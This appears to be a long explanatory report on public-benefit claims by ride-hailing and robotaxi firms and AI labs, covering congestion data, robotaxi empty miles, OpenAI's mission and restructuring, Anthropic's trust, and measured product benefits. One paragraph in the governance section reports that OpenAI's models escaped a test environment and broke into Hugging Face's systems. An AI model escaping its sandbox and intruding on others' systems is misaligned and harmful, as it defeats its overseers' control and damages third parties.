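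The best evidence of an improvement comes from outside the big cities. In *Do ride-hailing services worsen freeway congestion and air quality?*, Krishnamurthy and Ngo studied hourly traffic on California freeways from 2009 to 2015. After Uber entered a county, weekday freeway delay fell by about 13% on average. The reductions came at off-peak times and in less populated counties, while delay grew during the evening rush hour and in the five most populous counties. Delay also fell in counties where many people used transit, especially rail, which is consistent with some passengers combining an Uber with a train.

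The size of this improvement is doubtful. Krishnamurthy and Ngo also found that miles driven on freeways rose by 8% after Uber's entry, but Uber and Lyft together later made up no more than 2.7% of driving in any region that Fehr & Peers measured. Uber's cars alone can't explain such a large increase, so the counties it entered were probably changing in other ways too. The safest conclusion is that ride-hailing had only a slight effect on traffic in smaller cities and suburbs, and may have either raised or lowered it.

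### Did people share rides and give up their cars?

Pooling was far less common than the forecasts required. In 2016 Uber said uberPOOL made up nearly half of its trips in San Francisco. In surveys elsewhere, 13% to 20% of ride-hailing trips were booked as shared, and some of those cars never picked up a second party.

Suppose 100 people each book a four-mile ride, and 20 of them share the whole ride in pairs. They need 90 car trips. At San Francisco's share of empty miles, each trip involves five miles of driving, for a total of 450 miles. If everyone had driven alone, the total would have been 400. So at this level of pooling, ride-hailing adds traffic even if every passenger would otherwise have driven.

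If half of the passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, walked or stayed home, a share within the range surveys have found, the total without ride-hailing would have been only 200 miles. To match that, the cars would have to carry an average of 2.5 separate bookings per trip.

Uber (2018) reported that drivers served 35 million uberPOOL riders in 2017, and that cities might have seen another 314 million miles of driving if those riders "had instead driven by themselves". This is an upper limit on the savings, because Uber counted every rider as someone who would otherwise have driven alone. According to Human Transit's *Is Ride-Hailing to Blame for Rising Congestion?*, Schaller estimated that ride-hailing had added 5.7 billion miles of driving in the nine largest American metropolitan areas. That is about 18 times Uber's figure, though the two don't cover the same places.

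Car ownership hardly changed. San Francisco households had 1.08 cars on average in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016. Diao and colleagues found no significant change across 174 metropolitan areas, though ownership fell by about 1% in the ten areas where people use transit most. Another estimate, cited in an Econs.online review of the research, is that cars per person rose by 0.7% after ride-hailing arrived, possibly because some people bought cars to drive for Uber. None of these figures fits a trend toward the end of private car ownership by 2025, and most households in nearly every large American city still own a car.

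The hope that ride-hailing would bring riders to transit was not well supported either. Diao and colleagues estimated that transit ridership fell by 8.9% on average after the services arrived, and by about 16% after three years. An earlier study by Hall, Palsson and Price found that Uber increased ridership. Diao's team thinks the results differ because Hall's team counted each transit agency separately, which gave many small agencies a large influence on the average. Ride-hailing may well help people reach the limited bus services of small agencies while drawing passengers away from the larger networks in big cities. In San Francisco, rail ridership grew substantially over the period, but bus ridership did not.

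### Drunk-driving deaths

Uber also promised the public that a cheap ride home would keep drunk people from driving. In a January 2015 report with the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, it credited its service with reducing alcohol-related crashes among young drivers in California. This mechanism is more plausible than the one for traffic, because the drunk driver's car stays parked and a single replaced trip can prevent a death.

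Academic findings on traffic deaths are mixed. Greenwood and Wattal found that deaths in alcohol-related crashes in California fell after Uber's cheaper service arrived. Brazil and Kirk (2016) found no association between Uber's arrival and traffic deaths, including drunk-driving deaths, in the 100 most populous American metropolitan areas. Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) found that fatal crashes of all kinds rose by about 3% after ride-hailing came to a city.

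These findings can be partly reconciled, because ride-hailing may reduce drunk driving and still increase total crashes by putting more cars on the road for more miles. Like Li's work on congestion, the studies are also weakened by relying mostly on the date a service started rather than on how many people used it. Anderson and Davis (2021) used detailed trip data from Uber to compare places with heavy and light use. They estimated that ride-hailing had reduced alcohol-related traffic deaths in the United States by 6.1% and all traffic deaths by 4.0%.

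That is the strongest evidence in Uber's favor on any of its public promises, because it measures actual use. But it depends on records that Uber controls, so other researchers can't repeat the analysis unless Uber shares them.

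## Do robotaxis add traffic, and could that cancel the gain in safety?

Robotaxis probably add traffic, because Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on traffic speeds in any city. The extra driving is unlikely to cancel the reduction in injuries, but it is unclear whether it could cancel a reduction in deaths.

### Claims about cars and emissions

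Waymo has promised less about traffic than Uber and Lyft did. Waymo (2023) wrote that it encourages people to walk, cycle and take transit, and wants them to have easy access to an electric car when they need one. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Waymo's leaders see value in giving people "the confidence to choose alternatives to personal car ownership". Both statements describe aims without giving a number of cars or miles that anyone could check.

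Waymo's claim about emissions is more specific. According to Waymo's *A sustainable way to move*, every 500,000 trips prevent about 530 tons of carbon dioxide, and the cars make more than that many trips a week. The figure comes from a short calculation:

500,000 trips × 4.4 miles × 1.5 passengers × 161 grams ≈ 531 metric tons

Waymo's claimed emissions reduction of 161 grams per passenger-mile is California's 2026 target for ride-hailing companies. Waymo counts the whole target as a reduction because its electric cars have no exhaust.

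Waymo's *Avoided Emissions Methodology* assumes that another ride-hailing company would have provided every trip, so a trip counts as a full saving even if the rider would otherwise have taken the subway or stayed home. If half the trips were of that kind, the saving would be about 265 tons. The target falls to 30 grams in 2029 and to zero in 2030, so by this method the same trips would save about 99 tons a week in 2029 and nothing from 2030.

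### Empty miles in California

The best measurements come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger service in the state. Robotaxi operators must report their trips, passengers and mileage every quarter, though they can ask to keep parts of the reports confidential, according to CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The reports divide mileage into miles driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger. The first two are empty miles.

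In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) added up the reports from August 2023 through December 2025. Across 86.3 million miles and 13.8 million trips, Waymo's cars had a passenger aboard for 53.6% of the distance. The share started at 36% and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8, partly because the drive to the pickup became shorter as the fleet grew. Miles driven while waiting for a request showed no clear trend.

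The share of miles driven empty has since risen again, from 41.1% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9% in the third, Hubbard reported, as Waymo drove 18% more miles but gave 3% fewer rides. By those figures, about 85% of the added driving was empty, and empty miles per ride rose from roughly 2.8 to 3.9. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand during a slow July and August, or that cars were preparing to serve new areas. Either cause could be temporary.

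Human ride-hailing drivers also drive empty much of the time. Waymo's policy development and research manager, writing in Streetsblog USA (2026), put the empty share at roughly 40% and said the figure generally holds for autonomous fleets too. A passenger who switches from an Uber to a Waymo therefore adds little driving, but one who leaves their own car at home adds much more. Waymo's average ride in the third quarter was 4.25 miles long but required about 8.2 miles of driving.

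### Where the passengers come from

The effect on traffic also depends on how people would have traveled without robotaxis, and there is little evidence on that. Waymo reports, based on survey data, that about 36% of its San Francisco riders have used its cars to connect to transit. That figure includes riders who did so only once, even if they took a Waymo instead of the bus on all their other trips.

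A survey of human-driven ride-hailing gives some idea of how often such replacement happens. Researchers used an app to track the trips of 9,600 people in California's largest metropolitan areas, according to the San Francisco news site 48 Hills. More than half of the ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking, cycling or carpooling, or would not have happened without ride-hailing. Robotaxi passengers may differ, since many would otherwise take an Uber.

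The best evidence that robotaxis create new demand comes from *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a ride-hailing platform in Asia whose customers could request a robotaxi and a regular car at the same time. The app sent whichever was available, so chance largely decided who got a robotaxi. Customers who rode in one then took 23.2% more rides a week on the platform than they would otherwise have taken. Some of the increase came from people switching from rival apps. But customers who used only this platform also took more regular rides in areas with robotaxis, which suggests that some of the travel was new. The platform's records can't show whether the added rides replaced buses, walks or private cars.

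No study appears to have measured how robotaxis changed traffic speeds in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles or a Chinese city. One reason is that the fleets are still small. In a survey by the policy research center USC Schaeffer, 5% of people in Los Angeles had used a robotaxi in the past year, compared with about 28% who had used ordinary ride-hailing. In September 2026, Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California, less than a third of the 170,000 that Uber and Lyft gave on an average weekday in San Francisco alone in 2016.

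Researchers also lack the data to measure how robotaxis affect traffic. A street-by-street study of the kind that linked ride-hailing to San Francisco's delays requires data on where the cars were, and the public versions of Waymo's filings leave out the number of trips in each census tract.

### Forecasts and simulations

All the evidence on the effect of larger fleets comes from models. University of Texas at Arlington researchers combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found that automated vehicles would increase total driving by an average of 5.95%, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*. The estimated increase was smaller for shared vehicles than for privately used ones.

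In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans published a projection for New York, where Waymo did not yet carry passengers. Their report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, concludes that replacing an Uber or Lyft with a robotaxi would increase driving and congestion. The researchers assumed that Waymo's cars would drive 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, as in California, while New York's Ubers and Lyfts drive 0.49. Each mile with a passenger would then take 1.71 miles of driving instead of 1.49, or 14.8% more.

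The projected increase in traffic depends heavily on what the robotaxis replace. Kuntzman (2026) reported in *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 miles a day if they replaced no other cars. The same figures imply an increase of about 38,000 miles a day if they only took over existing Uber and Lyft trips.

Scarce parking can also add traffic. Waymo's cars in California are parked for about 58% of their empty time. If New York's curb space let them park for only 25% of their empty time, the fleet would drive another 62,000 miles a day.

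Waymo reasonably objects that California is a poor guide to New York, because a car in a denser city finds its next passenger nearby. The company also said in July that its empty share in California was falling, but the figures for that quarter showed a rise. At the newer share of 47.9%, the gap between robotaxis and New York's Ubers would be about 29% rather than 14.8%.

Waymo argues that cities could solve much of the problem by letting its cars wait at the curb. At Waymo's request, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Irvine simulated this and found that it cut empty miles by more than 60%. A 60% cut would lower the share of miles driven empty in California from its recent 48% to about 27%. The actual reduction there would probably be smaller, because Waymo's cars already park for more than half of their empty time.

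Waymo has a financial reason to limit empty miles, since it pays for them, while Uber leaves that cost to its drivers. But Waymo also gains from having more cars near customers, even if they drive empty. The third-quarter figures suggest that paying for empty miles doesn't by itself keep them down.

### Deaths per resident and deaths per mile

David Zipper, a senior fellow at MIT, and Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, argue that more driving could undo the safety gain. Waymo measures crashes per mile, but Koopman prefers deaths per resident, which he says is what "civilized countries" use. Deaths per resident rise when people drive more, even if the rate per mile stays the same.

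Zipper expects driving to increase because robotaxi rides are pleasant. Many San Franciscans already pay more for a Waymo than for an Uber, and cheaper rides could persuade people to travel more often and farther. Privately owned self-driving cars could make a commute of several hours bearable, or carry paying passengers while their owners work. If automated cars had 20% fewer crashes per mile and total driving grew by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

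Measuring safety per resident also captures gains that don't come from better drivers. Zipper cites Helsinki and Oslo, which have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider sidewalks, higher car fees and stricter enforcement.

But deaths or injuries per resident can also be misleading, because they include the risk of each new trip but not its value. A blind person who can now get to work alone is exposed to more traffic than before but is probably better off. The total number of people hurt is still the natural test of a claim about "making roads safer".

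### How much extra driving would cancel the gain

Total harm is the crash rate multiplied by the miles driven. The safety gain therefore disappears when driving grows by the same factor by which the rate has fallen. For injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate is 0.67 and the human benchmark is 3.77:

3.77 / 0.67 ≈ 5.6

So driving would have to grow to about 5.6 times its original level to cancel the 82% reduction. The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of how much safer the cars are.

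| Comparison with human drivers | Reduction per mile | Growth in driving that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Zipper's example | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Waymo in Los Angeles, injuries, without underreporting correction | 49% | 2.0 times |
| IIHS, police-reportable crashes | 68% | about 3 times |
| Waymo in all areas, injuries, without underreporting correction | 74% | 3.8 times |
| Waymo in all areas, injuries | 82% | 5.6 times |

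Robotaxis replace only some human driving, so 5.6 should be compared with the number of miles they drive for each human-driven mile they remove. That ratio can be fairly large, even though no city's total driving will grow to 5.6 times its present level.

Robotaxis add traffic partly by driving without passengers. Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) quoted Zipper as saying that these empty miles "seem to counteract the safety claims". If half of Waymo's miles are empty, its cars drive two miles for each passenger-mile and have 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-miles, which is still about 64% below the benchmark. Empty miles would therefore counteract only a small part of the safety gain. This calculation is illustrative because it applies California's share of empty miles to every city.

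The 64% reduction is relative to people driving themselves. Compared with an Uber that drives empty for 40% of its miles, the reduction would be 79%, because at the benchmark rate the Uber would have about 6.3 injury crashes per million passenger-miles.

Robotaxis also add miles when they carry passengers who would not otherwise have traveled by car. If half of their miles were empty, and half of their passengers would otherwise have taken transit, walked or stayed home, robotaxis would drive four miles for each human-driven mile they removed. For every million human-driven miles removed, they would have 2.68 injury crashes, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 29%.

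The San Francisco research on ride-hailing suggests that four is a plausible figure. Each additional ride-hailing car there replaced about 0.31 of another vehicle, so it took roughly 3.2 ride-hailing cars to replace one other vehicle.

Suppose a city's residents drive a billion miles a year, and robotaxis replace a tenth of those miles, driving four miles for each one they replace.

| | Before | After |
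|---|---|---|
| Miles by human drivers | 1,000 million | 900 million |
| Miles by robotaxis | 0 | 400 million |
| Injury crashes | 3,770 | 3,661 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 2.82 |

Injury crashes fall by 25% per mile but by only 3% per resident, so Zipper and Koopman are right that a rate per mile can greatly overstate the public's gain. Driving grows by 30%, as in Zipper's example, but crashes fall slightly here instead of rising, because the robotaxis are 82% safer rather than 20% safer.

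Their argument is stronger for deaths, the outcome they care about most. Waymo hasn't driven far enough to establish a death rate. If its cars caused only 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, four robotaxi miles for each human mile removed would cause 3.2 times as many deaths as the driving they replaced. The indirect evidence points to a much larger reduction, but it doesn't provide a number for this calculation.

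### Costs other than injuries

The break-even calculation leaves out the time people lose in traffic. Robotaxis could make a city's streets slightly safer but much slower. With 30% more traffic, as in the imaginary city, a drive that takes 11.5 minutes on a road at capacity would take about 14.3 minutes by the formula that traffic engineers use.

The calculation also leaves out the effect on transit. When a passenger switches from a train to a robotaxi, it includes the extra driving but not the train's lost fare. If enough passengers switch, the operator may run fewer trains for everyone else.

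Waymo's cars have no exhaust, but if they slow down the gasoline cars around them, those cars burn more fuel per mile. Waymo's estimate of avoided emissions doesn't include this effect because it compares only the trips themselves.

Cities can reduce any traffic that robotaxis add without giving up the safety gain. Open Plans recommends that New York consider fees on robotaxis, limits on their travel in dense areas with good transit, and more pickup and drop-off zones.

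Fees would do little about sudden failures, however. In March 2026, around 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan, stranding some passengers in fast-moving traffic, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). China responded by suspending new robotaxi licenses and preventing companies from adding cars to their fleets. Waymo's cars had similarly blocked intersections during San Francisco's blackout.

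## What do AI labs say they are for, and what does that bind them to?

AI labs describe their purpose in much broader terms than robotaxi firms do, and very little of it is legally binding. A court could not easily rule on whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has benefited humanity, because there is no agreed way to measure that. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the law does affect who chooses the directors and which interests those directors may consider when the mission conflicts with profit.

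### The stated missions

Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its Charter adds that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest.

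Anthropic wrote its purpose into its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company. The current wording commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. The earliest version, from 2021, committed it to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which was more specific about the areas to be improved.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which is a promise about access. When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, its stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe, which includes no promise to the public.

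### OpenAI's tax filings

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit parent still has to describe its mission on its yearly tax return, Form 990. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compares the wording on every return from 2016 to 2024 and notes that the Internal Revenue Service can use the description to judge whether an organization deserves its tax exemption.

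| Tax year | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First wording: to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return, while helping the world build "safe AI technology" and sharing plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world build it |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the AI "safely benefits humanity" |
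| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI's tax returns show six wordings of its mission statement, and therefore five changes. The word "safely" appears in only two of the six. On the 2020 return, for example, OpenAI wrote only that it wanted to help the world build "safe AI technology". Gioino wrongly reported in Fortune that OpenAI had changed the statement six times and that "safely" had been in every earlier filing.

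The word "safely" was a recent addition, but every OpenAI tax return from 2016 through 2023 mentioned safe AI in some form. The *Form 990* for 2023 describes AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return is the first whose mission statement leaves out both safety and freedom from financial return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the company restructured to give investors ordinary shares.

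### Does the new wording show a change in priorities?

Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed while reading OpenAI's tax return that its mission no longer mentioned safety. According to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, he considers the deletion an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. He concedes that the company's restructuring came with conditions meant to protect safety, but he thinks the deletion will make it hard to hold the directors to account for it.

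OpenAI responded that it had rephrased its mission and approach "to serve the same goal", Gioino reported. The company still writes on its website that the mission requires advancing AI's capability, safety and positive impact together. In the accomplishments section of the same 2024 return, OpenAI described the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity".

The purpose stated in the new sentence also predates the restructuring. OpenAI's articles of incorporation already gave its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The coalition behind the letter was then asking the authorities to stop the restructuring, so it had no reason to help OpenAI's case. The 2024 return made the tax wording match the legal purpose.

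The removal of "safely" is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed. The removal of the financial clause is better evidence, because OpenAI also stopped capping its investors' profits.

Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger. The shorter mission still rules out a catastrophe, which would plainly not benefit all of humanity, but it is less clear about smaller harms. If a chatbot helped millions of people and seriously harmed a few hundred, a director could more easily argue that it benefited humanity on balance than that it did so safely.

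OpenAI's actions are more informative than either wording. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. However, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said that the company had not pushed back.

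### What legal force does a mission have?

An ordinary company's mission has almost no legal force. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation that can rewrite the mission when it likes. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the words were not legally binding.

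A charity's mission has much more force. Its directors owe a duty to the mission, and the state attorney general can sue them on behalf of the people the charity is meant to serve. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, that state's elected attorney general represents them.

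OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the board of such a company pursues the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate for Ortutay how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's estimated worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

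But the board decides how much weight each interest gets. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue over the balance. Members of the public whom the company harms can't sue on that ground, although they may have other claims.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn from it. Microsoft's cap was 100 times its initial investment. In late 2024, other investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that it would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional company. OpenAI first planned to remove the nonprofit's control of the business but changed course after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

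OpenAI accepted the final terms of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in October 2025. Its nonprofit appoints every director of the new public benefit corporation, which has the same mission. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A San Francisco court settles disputes over the memorandum.

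These terms go well beyond what the law normally requires of a public benefit corporation, but the strictest of them covers only safety and security. OpenAI's directors can therefore weigh the mission against profit when the company sets prices or lobbies a legislature. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regrets that limit but calls the result a substantial improvement on the first plan.

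The nonprofit owns only 26% of the stock but still chooses all the directors. Ebrahim confuses ownership with control when writing that the nonprofit in effect gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. However, other shareholders can dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote.

The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board and so mostly oversee themselves. Ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of stock, which its board is free to give up.

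The Charter has less legal force than the rest of the agreement. OpenAI promised in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The company has agreed to publish the Charter as the principles it will follow. But the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to bind it fully, and *Not For Private Gain* found that it was not.

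The rule that directors must judge safety and security decisions by the mission alone applied to OpenAI's handling of an incident in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it was not required. After a server crashed, the company resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in these decisions, and outsiders have little means of seeing whether OpenAI follows the rule.

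### Anthropic's certificate and securities filing

Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust to oversee its mission. The trust's five trustees hold a special share with no financial value, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general oversees its mission as Delaware's oversees OpenAI's.

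The details make that majority less secure. Ortutay reports that the trust directly fills three of the board's seven seats. Stockholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. So neither side can fill a majority of the seats without the other. The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

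Gadinis noted that the trustees can't make the company's everyday decisions. If they disagree with one, they have to go through the effort of removing directors.

The next table compares what the directors of the three labs must consider and who can hold them to it.

| Lab | Where the purpose is written | What directors must consider | Who can act if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its website | The interests of Alphabet and its shareholders | Nobody outside Alphabet |
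| OpenAI, on safety and security | Certificate of incorporation | The mission only | The nonprofit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| OpenAI, on everything else | Certificate of incorporation | A balance of mission, profit and people affected | The nonprofit, by replacing directors, and stockholders |
| Anthropic | Certificate of incorporation | A balance of mission, profit and people affected | The trust, by replacing directors, and stockholders |

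Lévesque concludes that these differences matter little, because every lab needs so much capital that it resolves conflicts in favor of its financial interests. The delays Kolter described are a small piece of evidence against that view, but they don't settle the matter because OpenAI has not disclosed what they cost.

### Two announcements, sentence by sentence

OpenAI's announcements mix purposes, forecasts and measured effects, often within a paragraph. On February 27, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment and pointed to the use of OpenAI's products, including Codex, which writes software.

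| Statement | Type |
|---|---|
| The investment will help "bring frontier AI to more people" | Purpose |
| Through Codex, anyone can have "the power of a top engineer" | Effect, with no measurement |
| Codex has 1.6 million weekly users, over three times as many as in early January | Measurement of use |
| More people are producing software that "once required a full engineering team" | Effect, with no measurement |
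| More than 9 million paying business users rely on ChatGPT for work | Measurement of use |

The only figures about the products are user counts. Paying customers presumably get something worth the price, so the counts are some evidence that they benefit. The counts don't show how much customers gained or what happened to anyone else, such as the engineers whose work Codex now does. To support its claim about top engineers, OpenAI would have to compare what Codex users build with what those engineers build.

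OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, a 2026 strategy statement, is mostly about purpose. OpenAI wrote that everyone should have the chance of a "meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates", and that it aims to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". It also wrote that the economy "is beginning to reshape around AI", which describes an effect without measuring it.

The nonprofit's announcement is even harder to test. In an update on its foundation, OpenAI wrote that AI "has the potential to unlock extraordinary benefits", including faster medical breakthroughs and higher productivity. "Has the potential", like the "can" in Uber's promise to halve the number of cars in Los Angeles, describes only a possibility, so slow progress would not refute it.

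### Why nobody can measure "benefits all of humanity"

Testing OpenAI's mission would require an outcome to measure, but the company lists at least half a dozen hoped-for benefits, from medicine to public transport, and these can move in opposite directions. If AI raised productivity but lowered wages, an evaluator would have to decide how much added productivity made up for the lower wages, and people disagree about that for reasons that data can't resolve.

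Measuring OpenAI's public benefit would also require a comparison with what would have happened without ChatGPT. Many of its users would probably have turned to Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. OpenAI's own contribution is therefore the difference between ChatGPT and the next best product, plus the effect of speeding up the whole industry. Whether that speedup is a benefit is heavily disputed.

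The denominator, "all of humanity", has at least two meanings. Suppose an AI system changes the incomes of 100 people, so that 10 of them gain $10,000 each and the other 90 lose $500 each:

(10 × 10,000) − (90 × 500) = 55,000

If people gain $550 on average but nine in ten are worse off, a lab could call this a benefit to humanity as a whole, but not to all of humanity if "all" means each person. Anthropic's phrase "long-term" makes the gains and losses harder to count because it includes people not yet born.

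OpenAI came closest to setting a standard in its old tax returns, where it promised that the benefits would be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The example above would not meet that standard. OpenAI dropped the phrase from its 2024 return, a change that attracted far less attention than the removal of "safely". The Charter still includes broadly distributed benefits among its principles but sets no measure for them.

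The goal of a personal AGI for everyone on Earth is easier to measure, since it specifies a product and a population. However, it has no deadline, and it would measure access rather than benefit, so even a harmful product would meet it if everyone had one.

Anthropic has promised to put at least 5% of its stock into a fund for the public's benefit, and outsiders can check whether it does. Its founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Both commitments are about money, so Anthropic and its founders could keep them even if the company's AI did people no good. Experts told Ortutay that the company's securities filing leaves it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

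OpenAI has the more specific duty. Its agreement with California requires public reports, at least once a year, that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", but the agreement doesn't define progress. In September 2026, with the first report due soon, Not For Private Gain said the report should cover eight topics, including the safety committee's powers and staff, the directors' conflicts of interest and the effect of a stock market listing. All eight concern OpenAI's governance rather than how much people have benefited.

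## What has been measured of AI labs' products in use?

The best evidence is for weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's hurricane model has predicted storms' paths more accurately than most competing forecasts, and staff at the US government's hurricane center help evaluate its accuracy. For science, learning, work and health, the labs' evidence mostly covers how many people use their products, how much time users believe they save, and how well the models do on tests. Fewer studies have followed what happened to people, and they found gains in some settings and no gains, or harm, in others.

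### Why usage figures and test scores are not benefits

A benefit is an improvement in someone's life compared with what would have happened without the product. Usage figures, like the user counts in OpenAI's announcements, suggest that customers value a product, but they don't measure that improvement.

Labs also publish scores on standard tests, which they call benchmarks. For robotaxis, the word instead refers to the human crash rates they are judged against. A test score measures how well a model answers prepared questions on its own, but the benefit of using it also depends on what people ask and what they do with the answers.

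*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 1,298 British adults read descriptions of medical problems and said what the condition might be and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, assigned at random, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the same cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the group without them. Participants often left out important details or didn't follow the chatbot's advice. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only another trial with people could show that.

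Users' accounts of a product come closer to measuring outcomes than message counts do, but people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

### Weather: Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind wrote in *WeatherNext*, a post of August 6, 2026, that its model's cyclone forecasts "can give an extra day of warning". On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

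The National Hurricane Center (NHC) can check such a claim because it scores every forecast. Every six hours during a storm, it predicts the storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff reconstruct what the storm did and measure each forecast's error. They compare models only on the same set of forecasts, so leaving out hard ones can't improve a model's average.

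They also calculate "skill", which allows for some storms being easier to predict than others:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple formula that uses the storm's recent motion and how past storms moved, but no information about the current atmosphere. For three-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025, the baseline missed the storm's position by an average of 293.5 nautical miles, the NHC's official forecast by 81.4 and DeepMind's model by 66.5. The skill of the official forecast and DeepMind's model was therefore about 72% and 77%, respectively.

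The next table compares DeepMind's average error in 2025 with the official forecast's, using figures from the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). A negative number means DeepMind was more accurate.

| DeepMind's error relative to the official forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, storm's path | −15% | −18% | +3% |
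| Eastern Pacific, storm's path | +1% | −14% | −22% |
| Atlantic, wind speed | +1% | 0% | +7% |
| Eastern Pacific, wind speed | +9% | +23% | +18% |

DeepMind's model was usually better than the human forecasters at predicting where a storm would go. It was no better at predicting how strong a storm would be, and in the Pacific it was clearly worse. The samples are small. The five-day figures come from 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm. The model also wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five Pacific ones.

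The same data support the claim of an extra day, at least for a storm's path. DeepMind's three-day Atlantic forecasts missed by 66.5 nautical miles, while the leading European physics-based model's two-day forecasts missed by 65.2. The gain was smaller over the official forecast, which the public hears and which blends many models with human judgment. DeepMind's three-day forecast was about as accurate as the official one for 63 hours ahead, a gain of nine hours. In the eastern Pacific the gain was about 15 hours.

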